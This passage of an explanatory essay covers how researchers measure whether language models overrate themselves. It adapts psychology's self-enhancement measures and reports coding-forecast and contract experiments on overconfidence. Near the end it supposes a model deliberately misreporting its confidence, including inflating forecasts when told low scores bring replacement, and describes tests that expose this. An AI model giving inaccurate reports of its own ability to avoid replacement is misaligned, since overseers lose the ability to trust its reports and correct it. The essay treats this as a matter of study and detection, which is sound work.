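# Comparing language models' self-ratings with their measured performance as a test of self-enhancement

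## Self-enhancement as a gap between self-rating and criterion

Psychologists use the term self-enhancement for holding a more favorable view of oneself than the facts support. One way to measure it is to subtract what a test or an observer finds from people's ratings of themselves. Researchers now do the same with language models, which can estimate their own chances of getting something right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex review code that the same model had written for 100 software-engineering tasks and estimate the probability that each piece of code was correct. The average estimate was 73%, but the code passed 35% of the time.

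The 73% is a self-rating, which here means any statement a model makes about its own ability, work, traits or future behavior that can be expressed as a number. The 35% is the criterion, the outside measurement used to check the self-rating. Subtracting the criterion from the self-rating gives the signed gap, here 38 points in the favorable direction. A consistently positive gap is called inflation, and a consistently negative one is called deflation. When the self-rating is a forecast of success, a positive gap is usually called overconfidence.

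A 38-point error is large, but its size alone doesn't show what caused it. The model might overrate its own skill, or it might be too optimistic about code in general, whoever wrote it. The tests might also require more than the task description did. Psychologists have faced the same problem for decades in interpreting people's self-ratings.

### From the average peer to an outside criterion

The most common tool for detecting self-flattery in people has been a questionnaire about virtues that few people have in full, such as never swearing. But Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Over-Claiming Technique* that a person who denies ever swearing may be telling the truth.

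A second approach is to ask people to compare themselves with the average person. It appealed to researchers partly because traits such as honesty or attractiveness have no agreed objective test. Of a million people who took the SAT, the American college-entrance test, 70% rated themselves above average in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. In a survey at the University of Nebraska, 94% of the faculty called themselves above-average teachers. In *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) pooled 124 articles covering more than 950,000 people and found an effect of 0.78 standard deviations, larger for personality traits than for abilities.

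Figures like these are good evidence that some people overrate themselves, though not quite proof, because in a skewed distribution more than half of people can beat the mean (but never the median). They are much weaker evidence about any particular person. Suppose two managers each claim to negotiate better than nine colleagues out of ten, and one does while the other is about average. A measure based only on the claim gives both the same score, and so counts the good negotiator's accurate report as self-enhancement. In the mid-1990s Oliver John and Richard Robins, and separately Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder, objected that comparison with the average contains no indicator of external reality.

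A criterion, here each manager's measured results, solves this problem. Subtracting it from the manager's claim leaves a positive gap only for the middling manager. Psychologists call such scores criterion-discrepancy measures, and Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, treat them as the "gold standard" among measures of self-enhancement. They also concede that objective tests exist for only a few abilities, so each gap covers one narrow skill and may not generalize.

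The case for a criterion is even stronger with language models. A model that claims to outscore most people on a law exam may well be right, so researchers can't tell whether the claim is inflated until they grade its exam.

### Tests, observed behavior and other people's ratings

A test score is the simplest criterion. Paulhus and colleagues organized 137 students into small groups of strangers that met weekly for seven weeks. The students rated themselves and one another on qualities such as "intelligent", and each took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute IQ test, so the researchers could compare self-rated with tested ability. Ames and Kammrath made the same kind of comparison using a test of social perception, and ran a second study in which people judged their partners after a negotiation. Most participants overestimated how well they read others, and the worst performers overestimated their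 relative standing the most. Narcissism predicted how people rated their performance, but their actual performance did not.

Researchers can check self-rated abilities with tests, but to check self-reported conduct they need a record of what the person did, which is far more laborious to get. Gosling, John and colleagues (1998), in *Do People Know How They Behave?*, put business students into groups of six and gave them 40 minutes to divide a pot of bonus money among candidates. Immediately afterwards, the students reported how often they had performed each of 34 acts, such as settling a dispute or interrupting someone. Observers then counted the acts minute by minute on videotape, with usable recordings for 88 students. On average, for the desirable acts, 57% of the students reported more than the observers had counted, 24% reported fewer, and 19% matched the count.

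Participants in that experiment judged themselves in retrospect. In *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses*, European Canadians, Asian Canadians and Koreans instead predicted how they would behave on a set of tasks, and the researchers compared these predictions with their actual behavior. This design is closer to most work on language models.

When no test or recording exists, researchers use the judgments of friends, group members or professional assessors, assuming that the average of several informed observers is close to the truth. In 1994, for example, John and Robins asked people to evaluate their own performance in a group discussion and compared the answers with the judgments of independent observers. Gosling and colleagues report that 60% of the participants in that study rated themselves more favorably than the observers did. This is a majority, but some textbook accounts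 of "positive illusions" describe the habit as nearly universal.

Opinions are the weakest of these criteria. Observers often disagree. In the videotape study, any two observers' counts correlated at only .40 on average, even though both had watched the same footage and could rewind it. Observers' general impressions also affect their ratings, so an informant who likes somebody tends to rate that person as a good leader and as happy and well adjusted. Dufner and colleagues show how this can create a misleading association. If a researcher subtracts informants' ratings of leadership from self-ratings, then asks the same informants how well adjusted each person is, people whom the informants dislike get low leadership ratings, and hence large gaps, as well as low adjustment ratings. Self-enhancement then appears to go with poor adjustment, but the association may come entirely from the informants'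 impressions.

### An observed effect is not yet a motive

The word self-enhancement covers several things, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Self-Enhancement*, separate an observed effect (the self-rating is too high), an ongoing process (whatever mental activity raises it), a personality trait (the person does this habitually) and a motive (the person wants to see themselves favorably). They use a comparison with eating to explain that the effect does not establish the motive, just as an empty plate does not show that anyone was hungry.

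Some definitions treat self-enhancement as a tendency and others as a motivation. Dufner and colleagues define it as a tendency to hold unrealistically positive self-views, which a researcher could establish by measuring enough gaps between self-ratings and a criterion. Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner define it as the motivation to maintain or raise the positive aspects of one's self-concept, and no single gap can establish that motivation.

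Ordinary habits of thought can inflate self-ratings even without a motive to self-enhance. People rate themselves above average at riding a bicycle and below average at riding a unicycle. If vanity explained the first rating, it should raise the second too. A simpler account is that people think about how easy they would find the task and forget that everyone else would also find it easy or hard. Such habits account for a good share of the inflation, but Sedikides and Gregg do not think they explain all of it, since people still inflate their self-ratings when comparing themselves with one specific person, and do so more on traits they care about.

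The gaps in the videotape study had two sources. Students overreported socially desirable acts, as a wish to look good would predict. They also overreported acts that an outsider could hardly see, such as taking the opposite view just to be contrary, and underreported conspicuous ones. The two factors had nearly equal weight in the regression (.44 for desirability, −.39 for observability). The observability effect can be explained without a wish to look good, because people know their own intentions, which no camera records, and lose track of what they visibly did. Even the desirability effect does not prove a motive, because a student who sincerely believes she is cooperative may fill gaps in memory with cooperative acts.

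An experimenter has to manipulate a motive to show that it exists. Sedikides and Gregg point to studies in which researchers threaten or bolster people's self-regard and observe how they then behave. Self-handicapping is among their best examples. Some people sabotage their own preparation so that they will have an excuse if they fail, which protects their self-regard but worsens their performance. Miscalculation alone would not produce this behavior.

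### The dispute over benefits and harms

Much of the human research aimed to find out whether self-enhancement benefits people. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that inflated self-views are both common and good for people. Critics replied that self-enhancers are narcissistic and that others come to dislike them. In one study by Delroy Paulhus, groups of strangers rated self-enhancers favorably after the first meeting and unfavorably after the seventh.

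A short history from Paulhus's laboratory at the University of British Columbia traces much of the disagreement to the choice of measure. Taylor and Brown's supporters mostly asked people to compare themselves with the average person, while their critics mostly compared self-ratings with a criterion. Either choice can bias the result. Capable people have reason to call themselves above average, and their ability may also make them happier, so the first measure can attribute the benefits of ability to self-enhancement. Gaps between self-ratings and informants' opinions tend to bias the result against self-enhancement, for the reason given above.

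Dufner and colleagues pooled 299 samples with nearly 127,000 people. Self-enhancement was associated with better personal adjustment, including higher life satisfaction and fewer symptoms of depression, and the longitudinal studies suggested an effect over time. The social results were mixed. Self-enhancers made a good impression on people who had just met them, but had no such advantage with people who had known them for a long time. Those who inflated their competence and assertiveness seemed assertive but less warm to others. This is the best available summary of the dispute, but it doesn't isolate criterion gaps, because the analysis also counts narcissism scales and comparisons with the average person as measures of self-enhancement.

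### Calibration and discrimination

A self-assessment can be wrong in more than one way, and the signed gap measures only one of them. Suppose a coding agent attempts ten repairs, forecasts a 70% chance of success for each, and succeeds at seven. Its average forecast equals its success rate, so the signed gap is zero. The forecasts are also calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. But because all ten forecasts are the same, they do not help an engineer tell which three repairs to throw out.

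Suppose another agent, with the same seven successes, forecast 100% for each good repair and 80% for each bad one. Its average forecast is 94%, so it is overconfident by 24 points. Yet an engineer who rejected everything below 90% would discard exactly the bad repairs. This agent has good discrimination, meaning that its ratings separate successes from failures, whatever their average level. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The overconfident agent scores 1, which is perfect, and the agent that forecast 70% throughout scores 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing.

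A gap of zero does not guarantee calibration either. Suppose an agent forecasts a 40% chance of success for each of five repairs, and four succeed. It forecasts 100% for each of another five, and three succeed. Its average forecast and its success rate are both 70%, but only because it underestimated its success on the first five by as much as it overestimated it on the rest.

Psychologists have drawn the same distinction under other names. Zell and colleagues note that self-ratings can be biased on average and still rank people almost perfectly. In practice, they show a fair amount of bias and rank people rather poorly. A synthesis of 22 meta-analyses found a correlation of .29 between self-rated and measured ability. In the videotape study, the correlation between how often people reported an act and how often observers counted it averaged .40 for the acts observers could count most reliably.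 It ranged from .72 for telling a joke to ease the tension down to .03 for suggesting that every candidate get some money.

Paulhus and colleagues built a questionnaire that provides both the self-rating and the criterion. Respondents rate their familiarity with 150 names, events and products, 30 of which do not exist. Respondents who claim to know the real items but not the invented ones show good discrimination, while those who claim to know everything get a high bias score. The invented items serve as the criterion, so the researcher can detect this bias without a separate test.

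### What carries over to language models

Both the self-rating and the criterion are easy to obtain for a language model. The model will rate itself numerically, and for many tasks a program can check its performance, which avoids the weeks of coding videotapes that studies of people can require. But three assumptions that psychologists can usually make about a human respondent are harder to defend for a model.

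The most basic assumption is that the rating describes a stable self. When Paulhus and colleagues gave an early version of their questionnaire to 44 students twice, eight weeks apart, the two bias scores correlated at .80, which is decent evidence that each person overclaimed in the same way both times. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the reviewer that gave 73% was a separate run of the model that had written the code, with no memory of writing it, and an instruction to look for bugs cut the gap by about a third. This can still be called a self-rating because the same trained network did both jobs, but that requires a decision about what counts as the self, which nobody has to make when studying people.

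Psychologists have independent evidence that people want to think well of themselves, so that wish could plausibly explain a gap between people's self-ratings and their performance. A model might produce the same gap because it learned from text full of confident people, or because its developers rewarded answers that sounded assured. A useful check is to ask the model the same question about a capable AI assistant in general (a generic-agent control). If it forecasts 73% for that assistant too, general optimism about AI systems would be enough to explain the figure.

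Finally, each score in human studies comes from a different person. Gosling and colleagues had 88 students, so they could report that a majority overreported and that the more narcissistic ones did so more (a correlation of .27). The 73% is an average over 100 answers from a single model. More tasks would estimate that model's gap under that prompt more precisely, but they would not add respondents, and the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are too few to support a correlation like the one between overreporting and narcissism.

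## How the gap is calculated and what else can produce it

### The difference score

If S is a model's self-rating and T is its result on the criterion, the signed gap is a simple difference:

D = S − T

For a set of tasks, S is usually the model's average forecast of success, and T is the share of tasks it completes successfully. Averaging D over many models shows whether they overrate themselves as a group. Researchers also use D to compare individual models, but it can be badly misleading for that purpose.

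Suppose three models each predict that they will answer 75% of a set of questions correctly, and that this prediction is unrelated to each model's actual ability.

| Model | Claimed | Achieved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 75% | 30% | +45 points |
| Middling | 75% | 60% | +15 points |
| Strong | 75% | 90% | −15 points |

The weakest model appears to overrate itself the most and the strongest appears modest, even though all three gave the same self-rating with no information about their own performance. The gaps differ only because the models' performance differs.

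If the gap D is a model's self-rating S minus its measured performance T, then across a pool of models, Cov(D, T) = Cov(S, T) − Var(T). This covariance is negative whenever self-ratings rise, on average, by less than one point for each extra point of performance. So if a plot of the gap against benchmark scores shows larger gaps among weaker models, the slope may come entirely from subtracting T. The same problem can arise when the gap is plotted against anything that rises with T, such as a model's size or release date.

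This matters less when self-ratings follow performance closely. In *Self-Enhancement Bias and Error*, a doctoral dissertation by Heck (2017), 189 people took a 20-question sports quiz and then estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. Their estimates rose by 0.93 for each extra correct answer, so subtracting the score gave the gap a slope of only −0.07 against the score. For the three models above, self-ratings do not rise with performance, so the subtraction produces a slope of −1.

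Successive versions of one model can produce the same pattern. If the three rows of the table were three generations, the gap would fall from +45 to −15 points because performance rose while the self-rating stayed at 75%. That fall would not show that the developer had made the model humbler. A change in the gap is the change in S minus the change in T, so a report of a falling gap needs to give both. A better check is to give the newest version harder questions until it answers only 30% correctly. If its self-rating is still 75%, the gap is back at +45 points, and only its performance has improved. If its self-rating drops to about 30%, it has become better at estimating its own performance.

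Difficulty can make the same respondent look vain by one measure and modest by another. Heck describes a recurring pattern in human studies in which low scorers overestimate their own score but correctly believe they did worse than others, while high scorers underestimate their score but correctly believe they did better. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimation, which is overrating one's own performance, from overplacement, which is overrating it relative to others'. They note that researchers have often treated the two as interchangeable forms of self-enhancement. The signed gap measures only overestimation, so a model that fails most of a hard benchmark may have a large positive gap and still rank itself below its competitors.

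### Scales that do not match

Subtracting measured performance from a self-rating makes sense only if both are on the same scale. They are when a model forecasts the percentage of questions it will answer correctly, but a rating on a personality questionnaire has to be converted first. Suppose a model rates itself 6 out of 7 on the statement "I give truthful answers", and testers find that 85% of its answers are truthful. If 1 on the scale means 0% and 7 means 100%, a 6 converts to 83%, and the model slightly underrates itself. If the researcher instead divides 6 by 7, the result is 86%, and the model slightly overrates itself. Neither conversion is obviously right, because the 6 may not represent a percentage at all. It could mean that the model is more truthful than most, or that truthfulness is important to it.

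The remedy is to ask for the self-rating in the units of the criterion, such as how many out of 100 answers to questions like these will be truthful. The videotape study described earlier did this by asking students how often they had performed acts that observers then counted. The question also has to describe the same test that the criterion uses. A coding model's forecast of 70% may refer to code that does what the user wanted, while the criterion counts only code that passes a set of hidden tests.

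Some researchers prefer to standardize the two measures so they can be compared. For each measure, they subtract the pool's average from every score and divide by the pool's standard deviation, which expresses each score as a distance from the average. This removes the units, but also any inflation that the models share. Suppose three models have self-rated success rates of 80%, 85% and 90% and measured rates of 30%, 35% and 40%. Each self-rating is 50 points too high, but after standardizing, both sets of scores become −1, 0 and +1, so every gap is zero.

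Standardized gaps average zero in any pool, however highly the models rate themselves. If every model overrates itself by a different amount, some will still appear self-effacing because they overrate themselves less than average. The scores can therefore show which models rate themselves more favorably than the rest of the pool, but not whether any model overrates itself. Adding one model that greatly overrates itself also changes the scores of all the others.

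### Residual scores

Regression offers another way to compare measures in different units. The researcher fits a line that predicts self-ratings from criterion scores, then records how far each self-rating lies above or below it:

predicted S = a + bT

R = S − predicted S

A positive residual R means that a respondent rated itself higher than respondents with the same result usually do. In 1998 Delroy Paulhus and Oliver John used such residuals to measure bias, with acquaintances' ratings as the criterion. Dufner and colleagues recommend residuals to avoid the misleading association described earlier, in which subtracting informants' ratings makes self-enhancers look poorly adjusted.

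Residuals work fairly well for the three models that all claimed 75%. The fitted line is flat at 75% and all three residuals are zero, so the weak model no longer looks more self-enhancing than the strong one. But the residuals also hide the weak model's 45 points of overconfidence. Because residuals average zero by construction, they cannot show whether self-ratings are inflated across a whole pool, and standardized scores have the same limitation.

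Residuals can also mislead when the criterion is noisy, because noise flattens the fitted line. Suppose every model in a pool rates its own ability accurately, but a short test measures that ability with some random error. The average is 60%, and the fitted line rises by only 0.8 points for each point on the test. A model whose true ability and test score are both 90% reports 90%, but the line predicts 84%, so its residual is +6. A model whose true ability and test score are both 30% reports 30%, but the line predicts 36%, so its residual is −6. Both self-ratings are accurate, yet the strong model appears to overrate itself and the weak one to underrate itself. The difference score produced the opposite pattern, so a ranking of models that holds up under both methods is more trustworthy than one that appears under only one of them.

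A residual compares a model with others that perform equally well, so the method needs a fair number of models. With only three or four, the regression line depends too heavily on each one to be very useful.

### Condition-based regression

Psychologists who study the benefits of self-enhancement have traditionally computed each person's gap and then correlated it with an outcome such as happiness. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, in *Enhanced versus simply positive* (2018), proposed replacing this method with condition-based regression analysis. They defended their proposal the same year in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement Effects*, using four invented people to illustrate the problem with the older method.

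| Person | Happiness H | Self-rating S | Criterion T | Gap S − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Tom | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Kate | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ray | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Happiness in this example is exactly twice the self-rating, regardless of ability. Sam and Tom give themselves the same rating and are equally happy, although Sam overrates himself far more. But the gap still correlates with happiness at .38, so a researcher using the two-step method would conclude that people who overrate themselves more tend to be happier. The correlation arises because the gap is calculated partly from the self-rating, which predicts happiness.

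Condition-based regression keeps the two components apart:

H = β₀ + β₁S + β₂T + e

Humberg and colleagues conclude that self-enhancement is associated with greater happiness only if β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative. A positive β₁ means that, of two people with the same ability, the one with the higher self-view is happier. A negative β₂ means that, of two people with the same self-view, the less able one is happier. In both comparisons, the happier person has the larger gap. The four people above meet the first condition (β₁ = 2) but not the second (β₂ = 0), so under this method they correctly show no effect of self-enhancement.

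An equivalent version of the test requires that |β₁ − β₂| − |β₁ + β₂| be greater than zero and that β₁ be greater than β₂. It is less intuitive, but only the first condition has to be statistically significant.

Humberg, Dufner, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019) used the method to test competing theories of how self-enhancement affects people, based on people's views of their own intelligence. Thinking well of oneself was the best predictor of most measures of adjustment, whether or not the opinion was accurate, though self-enhancement also had some specific effects. This suggests that some of the benefits earlier studies credited to inflated self-views come simply from having positive ones.

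The method cannot detect whether language models inflate their self-ratings. If every model in a pool raised its self-rating by 20 points, β₀ would change and the other two coefficients would stay the same. The method could test whether models that overrate themselves also behave differently, for example by submitting work more often without asking for review. That would take dozens of models, and their self-ratings would have to differ enough from their results for the regression to separate the effects of the two. Separating them is rarely a problem in people, because self-rated and tested ability are only modestly related.

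### The dispute with Krueger

Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf (2017) rejected the new method in *Self-enhancement: Conceptualization and Assessment*. They agreed that correlating a gap with an outcome is a bad test, but argued that the regression has the same fault, because β₁ − β₂ depends on β₁ much as S − T depends on S. If self-ratings alone have a strong effect on happiness, β₁ will be large and the difference will be positive, even if self-enhancement has no effect. They supported this argument with simulations, and also argued that most traditional researchers mean β₁ alone when they refer to a self-enhancement effect.

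Humberg and colleagues replied that the arithmetic was correct but applied to a test they had never proposed. Their method requires β₁ and β₂ to be significant and opposite in sign, so it finds no effect when β₁ is 5 and β₂ is 3, even though the difference is positive. As for β₁, they doubted that researchers who compute a discrepancy are interested in the self-rating alone. Krueger's group had conceded that requiring significant coefficients of opposite sign might give a "conservative test". Humberg's group agreed in the sense that the two conditions prevent the kind of false positives that the older method produces.

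Humberg's group has the stronger argument here, because showing that one condition is insufficient does not refute a test that requires two. Klaus Fiedler then raised a different objection in *Suppressor effects in self-enhancement research* (2021). He argued that the method goes wrong when one predictor changes how the other appears to relate to the outcome. For instance, able people might be happier overall because they think well of themselves, while among people with the same opinion of themselves, the abler ones are less happy. The method could then show an effect of self-enhancement even though ability and happiness rise together. Defenders of the method answered that the gap really was associated with the outcome in all of Fiedler's simulated data.

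More fundamentally, Krueger doubts that a gap between self-rating and criterion should be called self-enhancement. Humberg's group said his alternative was worth developing but irrelevant to the statistics.

### True claims and false ones

That alternative draws on signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a real signal from noise. It tests whether someone's claim to be better than average is true. Heck calls the claim itself self-enhancement bias and uses the term self-enhancement error only when the claim is false. In the sports quiz, participants estimated their own score and the average person's, and Heck sorted them by whether they beat the median.

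| | Scored above the median | Scored at or below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to beat the average | 79 (hits) | 44 (false alarms) |
| Did not claim to | 14 (misses) | 52 (correct rejections) |

Of the 123 people who claimed to be better than average, 79 were right and 44 were wrong. Treating a positive difference score as a sign of error flags 89 people, but only 34 of them had made a false claim, and it misses the other 10 who had. Heck concludes that difference scores overdiagnose error.

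This distinction affects how others see a person who boasts. In Heck and Krueger's *Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error* (2016), people read about someone who had claimed to beat the average on an intelligence test. They rated his competence more than two standard deviations higher if the claim was true than if it was false. But they rated him as less moral than people who had made no such claim, and as least moral when his claim was false.

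Still, part of the overdiagnosis follows from the definition. Someone who answers 16 questions correctly but believes they got 19 right has overestimated their score by three, yet counts as a hit as long as they beat the median and said so. The four categories also ignore size, so a person who misses the median by one question is in the same category as one who misses it by ten. Heck fairly objects that a difference score treats anything other than an exact match as bias. He cites a study of charitable giving in which overpredicting one's donation by a single cent would have counted as bias. But researchers can solve that by treating small gaps as accurate.

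Comparison with the median is also a problem for language models because the pool of models keeps changing. An unchanged model that claims to be above average may be right one year and wrong the next, because stronger models have arrived. Krueger's distinction works better if the claim is about a particular task. A researcher can ask the model whether it will solve each problem, then count how many of its "yes" answers were true and how many were false.

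### Two models with the same gap

Counting true and false claims task by task shows differences that the average gap hides. Suppose two models each solve four of the same ten tasks. The first, the "flat" model, forecasts a 0.7 chance of success on every task. The second, the "sorting" model, forecasts 1.0 on the four tasks it solves and 0.5 on the six it fails. Its average forecast is (4 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.7, so both models have a gap of +0.30.

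To calculate AUROC, a researcher pairs every success with every failure, which gives 24 pairs here, and finds the share of pairs in which the success got the higher forecast, counting a tie as half. The sorting model gets all 24 pairs right and scores 1.0. The flat model ties on all 24 and scores 0.5.

Both models are overconfident by the same amount, but only the sorting model's forecasts help distinguish the tasks it passed from those it failed. Subtracting 0.3 from the flat model's forecasts would lower them to 0.4, which matches its success rate, but they would still not show which tasks it had failed. A high AUROC does not prove that a model has self-knowledge, because its forecasts might only reflect which tasks are hard for everyone.

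The example also shows why researchers should not calculate the gap separately for failed tasks. The sorting model's gap is 0 on its successes and +0.5 on its failures, and the flat model's is −0.3 and +0.7. Forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't be positive on a success or negative on a failure. Any model will therefore appear overconfident on the tasks it failed unless it forecast 0 for all of them.

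### Rival explanations of a positive gap

If a researcher avoids these pitfalls and still finds that a model's self-ratings are too high, there are at least seven possible explanations. Several may apply at once. For example, one might account for 10 points of a 40-point gap and another for 15.

The most mundane explanation is a habit of giving high numbers, like that of the three models that always said 75%. A researcher can test for it by adding some trivially easy tasks and some impossible ones. If the forecasts barely change, habit is probably the explanation. Another test is to reverse the question. A model that puts its chance of success at 75% and, in a fresh conversation, also puts its chance of failure at 75% is repeating a number without assessing the task. Forecasts that follow difficulty, and pairs of answers that add up to about 100%, are evidence against habit, though a milder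 habit could still add a few points to every answer.

General optimism about AI systems is harder to rule out. The human equivalent is judging everybody generously. Leising and colleagues (2015) point out that this may be why some people rate themselves more favorably than others rate them, and that people who rate themselves higher than they rate others may really be better. Building on work by Virginia Kwan and others, they made both comparisons. They filmed 201 people doing 17 tasks, such as telling a joke, singing a song and complaining to an imaginary neighbor about loud music. Participants then rated their own video and those of four strangers, and four other people rated every participant. The self-enhancement that remained after allowing for how participants judged others and how others judged them was as good a predictor of self-rated intelligence as tested intelligence was.

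For a language model, the corresponding test is the generic-agent control described earlier, where equal forecasts point to general optimism. A higher forecast for itself is harder to interpret. Suppose it forecasts 70% for itself and 60% for another system, and they achieve 40% and 30%. It overrates both by 30 points and shows no favoritism, because it really is the better of the two. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two gaps:

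self-specific inflation = (S for self − T for self) − (S for other − T for other)

In the generic-agent control, "a capable AI assistant" refers to no particular system, so there is no T to put in the second bracket. A study can avoid this problem by showing the model a single piece of work, labeling it sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as another system's, and comparing the ratings. The work is equally good under either label, so T cancels out.

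A gap that comes from mismatched scales should change when the researcher asks the question differently. If a model's self-rating is inflated on a seven-point scale but its estimate of how many of 100 cases will go well is not, the conversion probably created the gap. If the model overrates itself by a similar amount in both formats, the scale is not the cause.

A gap can also appear when the model is right and the criterion is wrong. Tests that reject correct answers, a known problem with coding benchmarks, make any accurate forecaster look overconfident. To detect this, experts need to check the grading of both passes and failures. Suppose a model forecasts 70% success on 100 tasks and 40 pass the tests. The experts find that 20 of the 60 failures were correct and 5 of the 40 passes were not. The true success rate is 55%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. If the experts had checked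 only the failures, they would have put the success rate at 60% and attributed 20 points of the gap to the tests instead of 15. If an audit leaves the success rate unchanged, grading errors don't explain the gap.

A model may also repeat a description of itself that it learned in training. Developers commonly train models to present themselves as helpful and honest, and a model can learn to do this regardless of how it behaves. If so, inflated ratings should be concentrated in the traits the developer emphasized, and the inflation should appear or grow after the stage of training that taught them. The best test would be to change the model's behavior through further training that never mentions the trait. If the model becomes less honest but rates its honesty as highly as before, it is probably repeating what it learned, whereas a rating that falls with the behavior means the model has some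 other source of information about itself. Training can also lead a model to underrate itself, for example by teaching it to apologize for its limitations.

A model is deliberately misreporting if it has a more accurate estimate than the one it gives. Its choices can provide evidence of this. A model that forecasts 90% success but, when allowed to, hands tasks to another system, mainly ones it would have failed, is acting on a lower estimate than it states. The same is true of a model whose stated forecasts rise when it is told that low scores will lead to its replacement, while its choices stay the same. A change in the stated forecast alone is weaker evidence, because the model may just be responding to a cue about what answer is expected. If the model acts on its inflated forecasts and fails as a result, there is less reason to suspect deliberate misreporting.

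The remaining explanation is that the model overrates itself in particular. The best evidence would be that it rates identical work higher when the work is labeled as its own, in several question formats and against a criterion that experts have checked. The model should also show this preference in its choices, for example by keeping tasks that it would do better to hand over. This explanation fails if work labeled as the model's own loses its advantage when the labels are swapped. An advantage that survives the swap shows self-enhancement but is not evidence of a motive, since a model could favor work labeled as its own just because it learned from a lot of text in which writers defend what they wrote.

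## Predictions of success made before a task

People who rate their own cooking on a questionnaire usually answer from a general impression of their ability, with no dish in front of them. The closest equivalent for a language model is a forecast, in which a researcher shows the model a task, asks how likely the model is to succeed, and has it attempt the task separately. A rating given after the model has written an answer also depends on how well it checks work, because it can look for mistakes in that answer. Kadavath and colleagues collected such forecasts on knowledge questions as early as 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

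Forecasts are harder to get from reasoning models, which generate hidden text before they reply. A model asked to predict whether it can write a short function can write the whole function in that hidden text, then give a forecast about work it has already done. To prevent this, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) switched off hidden reasoning for short tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, but the reasoning models then worked without a step they normally rely on.

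### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks. Each model read a task and gave the probability that it would solve it in a single attempt. The researchers instructed the model not to solve the problem yet, and warned that it might have to do so later and that failing then would be a very costly mistake. Separately, they gave the same model the task and checked whether its code was correct.

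Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most still discriminated better than chance, giving higher forecasts on average to the tasks they went on to solve. More capable Llama and GPT models were not reliably better on either measure. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability and discrimination seemed to improve, but most Claude models still discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models.

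The gap in the Claude family could have shrunk because the forecasts fell or because the code improved. The second explanation is favored by how the researchers ranked the models, which was by average score on four benchmarks, including BigCodeBench itself. The gap would therefore tend to shrink even in a family whose forecasts never changed. The Llama and GPT families were ranked the same way but showed no such trend, which suggests that their forecasts rose along with their performance. The improvement in discrimination is better evidence that the stronger Claude models assess tasks more accurately, because shifting all of a model's forecasts by the same amount doesn't change its AUROC.

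The wording of the question may have widened the gap for the reasoning models. It mentioned a single attempt but did not say that hidden reasoning would be off. If a model forecast its performance under normal conditions, its forecast would have included the benefit of hidden reasoning. This cannot explain the whole result, because the models that never use hidden reasoning were overconfident too.

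### Nine contracts in a row

In a second experiment, the model acted as a software contractor and received nine offers, one after another, each for a BigCodeBench task. For each offer, it stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. All the earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, and the model was instructed to treat any failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

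The researchers drew the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the offers were solvable overall. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released after this set was built, so for those two models the researchers replaced any task whose result did not match its solvable or unsolvable label. A model that accepted or declined every offer would break even on average. A perfect forecaster would earn an average of $4.50 over the nine contracts.

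In this design the success rate is 50% for every model, so the gap between forecasts and success can shrink only if the forecasts fall. This removes the ambiguity about the Claude models' shrinking gap. All the models' average forecasts stayed above 50% through the ninth contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell somewhat, while GPT 4.1's hardly changed. Experience of failure therefore lowered Sonnet 3.5's forecasts, but this does not show that newer Claude models start with lower forecasts.

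Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 learned the most, judging by their profits. GPT 4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and earned roughly nothing. More capable models generally did better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

The improvement in profits came mainly from declining more contracts. By the fifth contract, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, the same share as a perfect forecaster, even though its stated confidence had fallen much less than its acceptance rate and its discrimination had not improved. A cutoff for accepting contracts can produce this pattern. For example, a model that accepts any contract it rates above 72% would accept nine of ten contracts if its forecasts were 95, 90, 90, 85, 85, 80, 80, 75, 75 and 70%. If it lowered every forecast by 10 points, its average forecast would drop only from 82.5% to 72.5%, but it would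 accept five.

Profit can rise even though the order of the forecasts, and therefore AUROC, has not changed. Suppose five of the ten contracts are solvable, four of them are among the top five forecasts, and the contract rated 70% is not solvable. Accepting nine contracts yields five successes and four failures, for a profit of $1. Accepting only the top five yields four successes and one failure, for a profit of $3. The model could have used its original forecasts to choose better contracts, but it makes no use of them when it accepts nearly everything.

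### Whether the choices match the forecasts

If a model's choices reflected a lower estimate of its chance of success than the one it stated, that would suggest deliberate misreporting. Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model accepted contracts it rated above some cutoff and declined those below, allowing the cutoff to vary with the model's profit so far. Nearly all decisions fit this pattern.

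They then used the cutoffs to calculate how much each model valued money. At the cutoff, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

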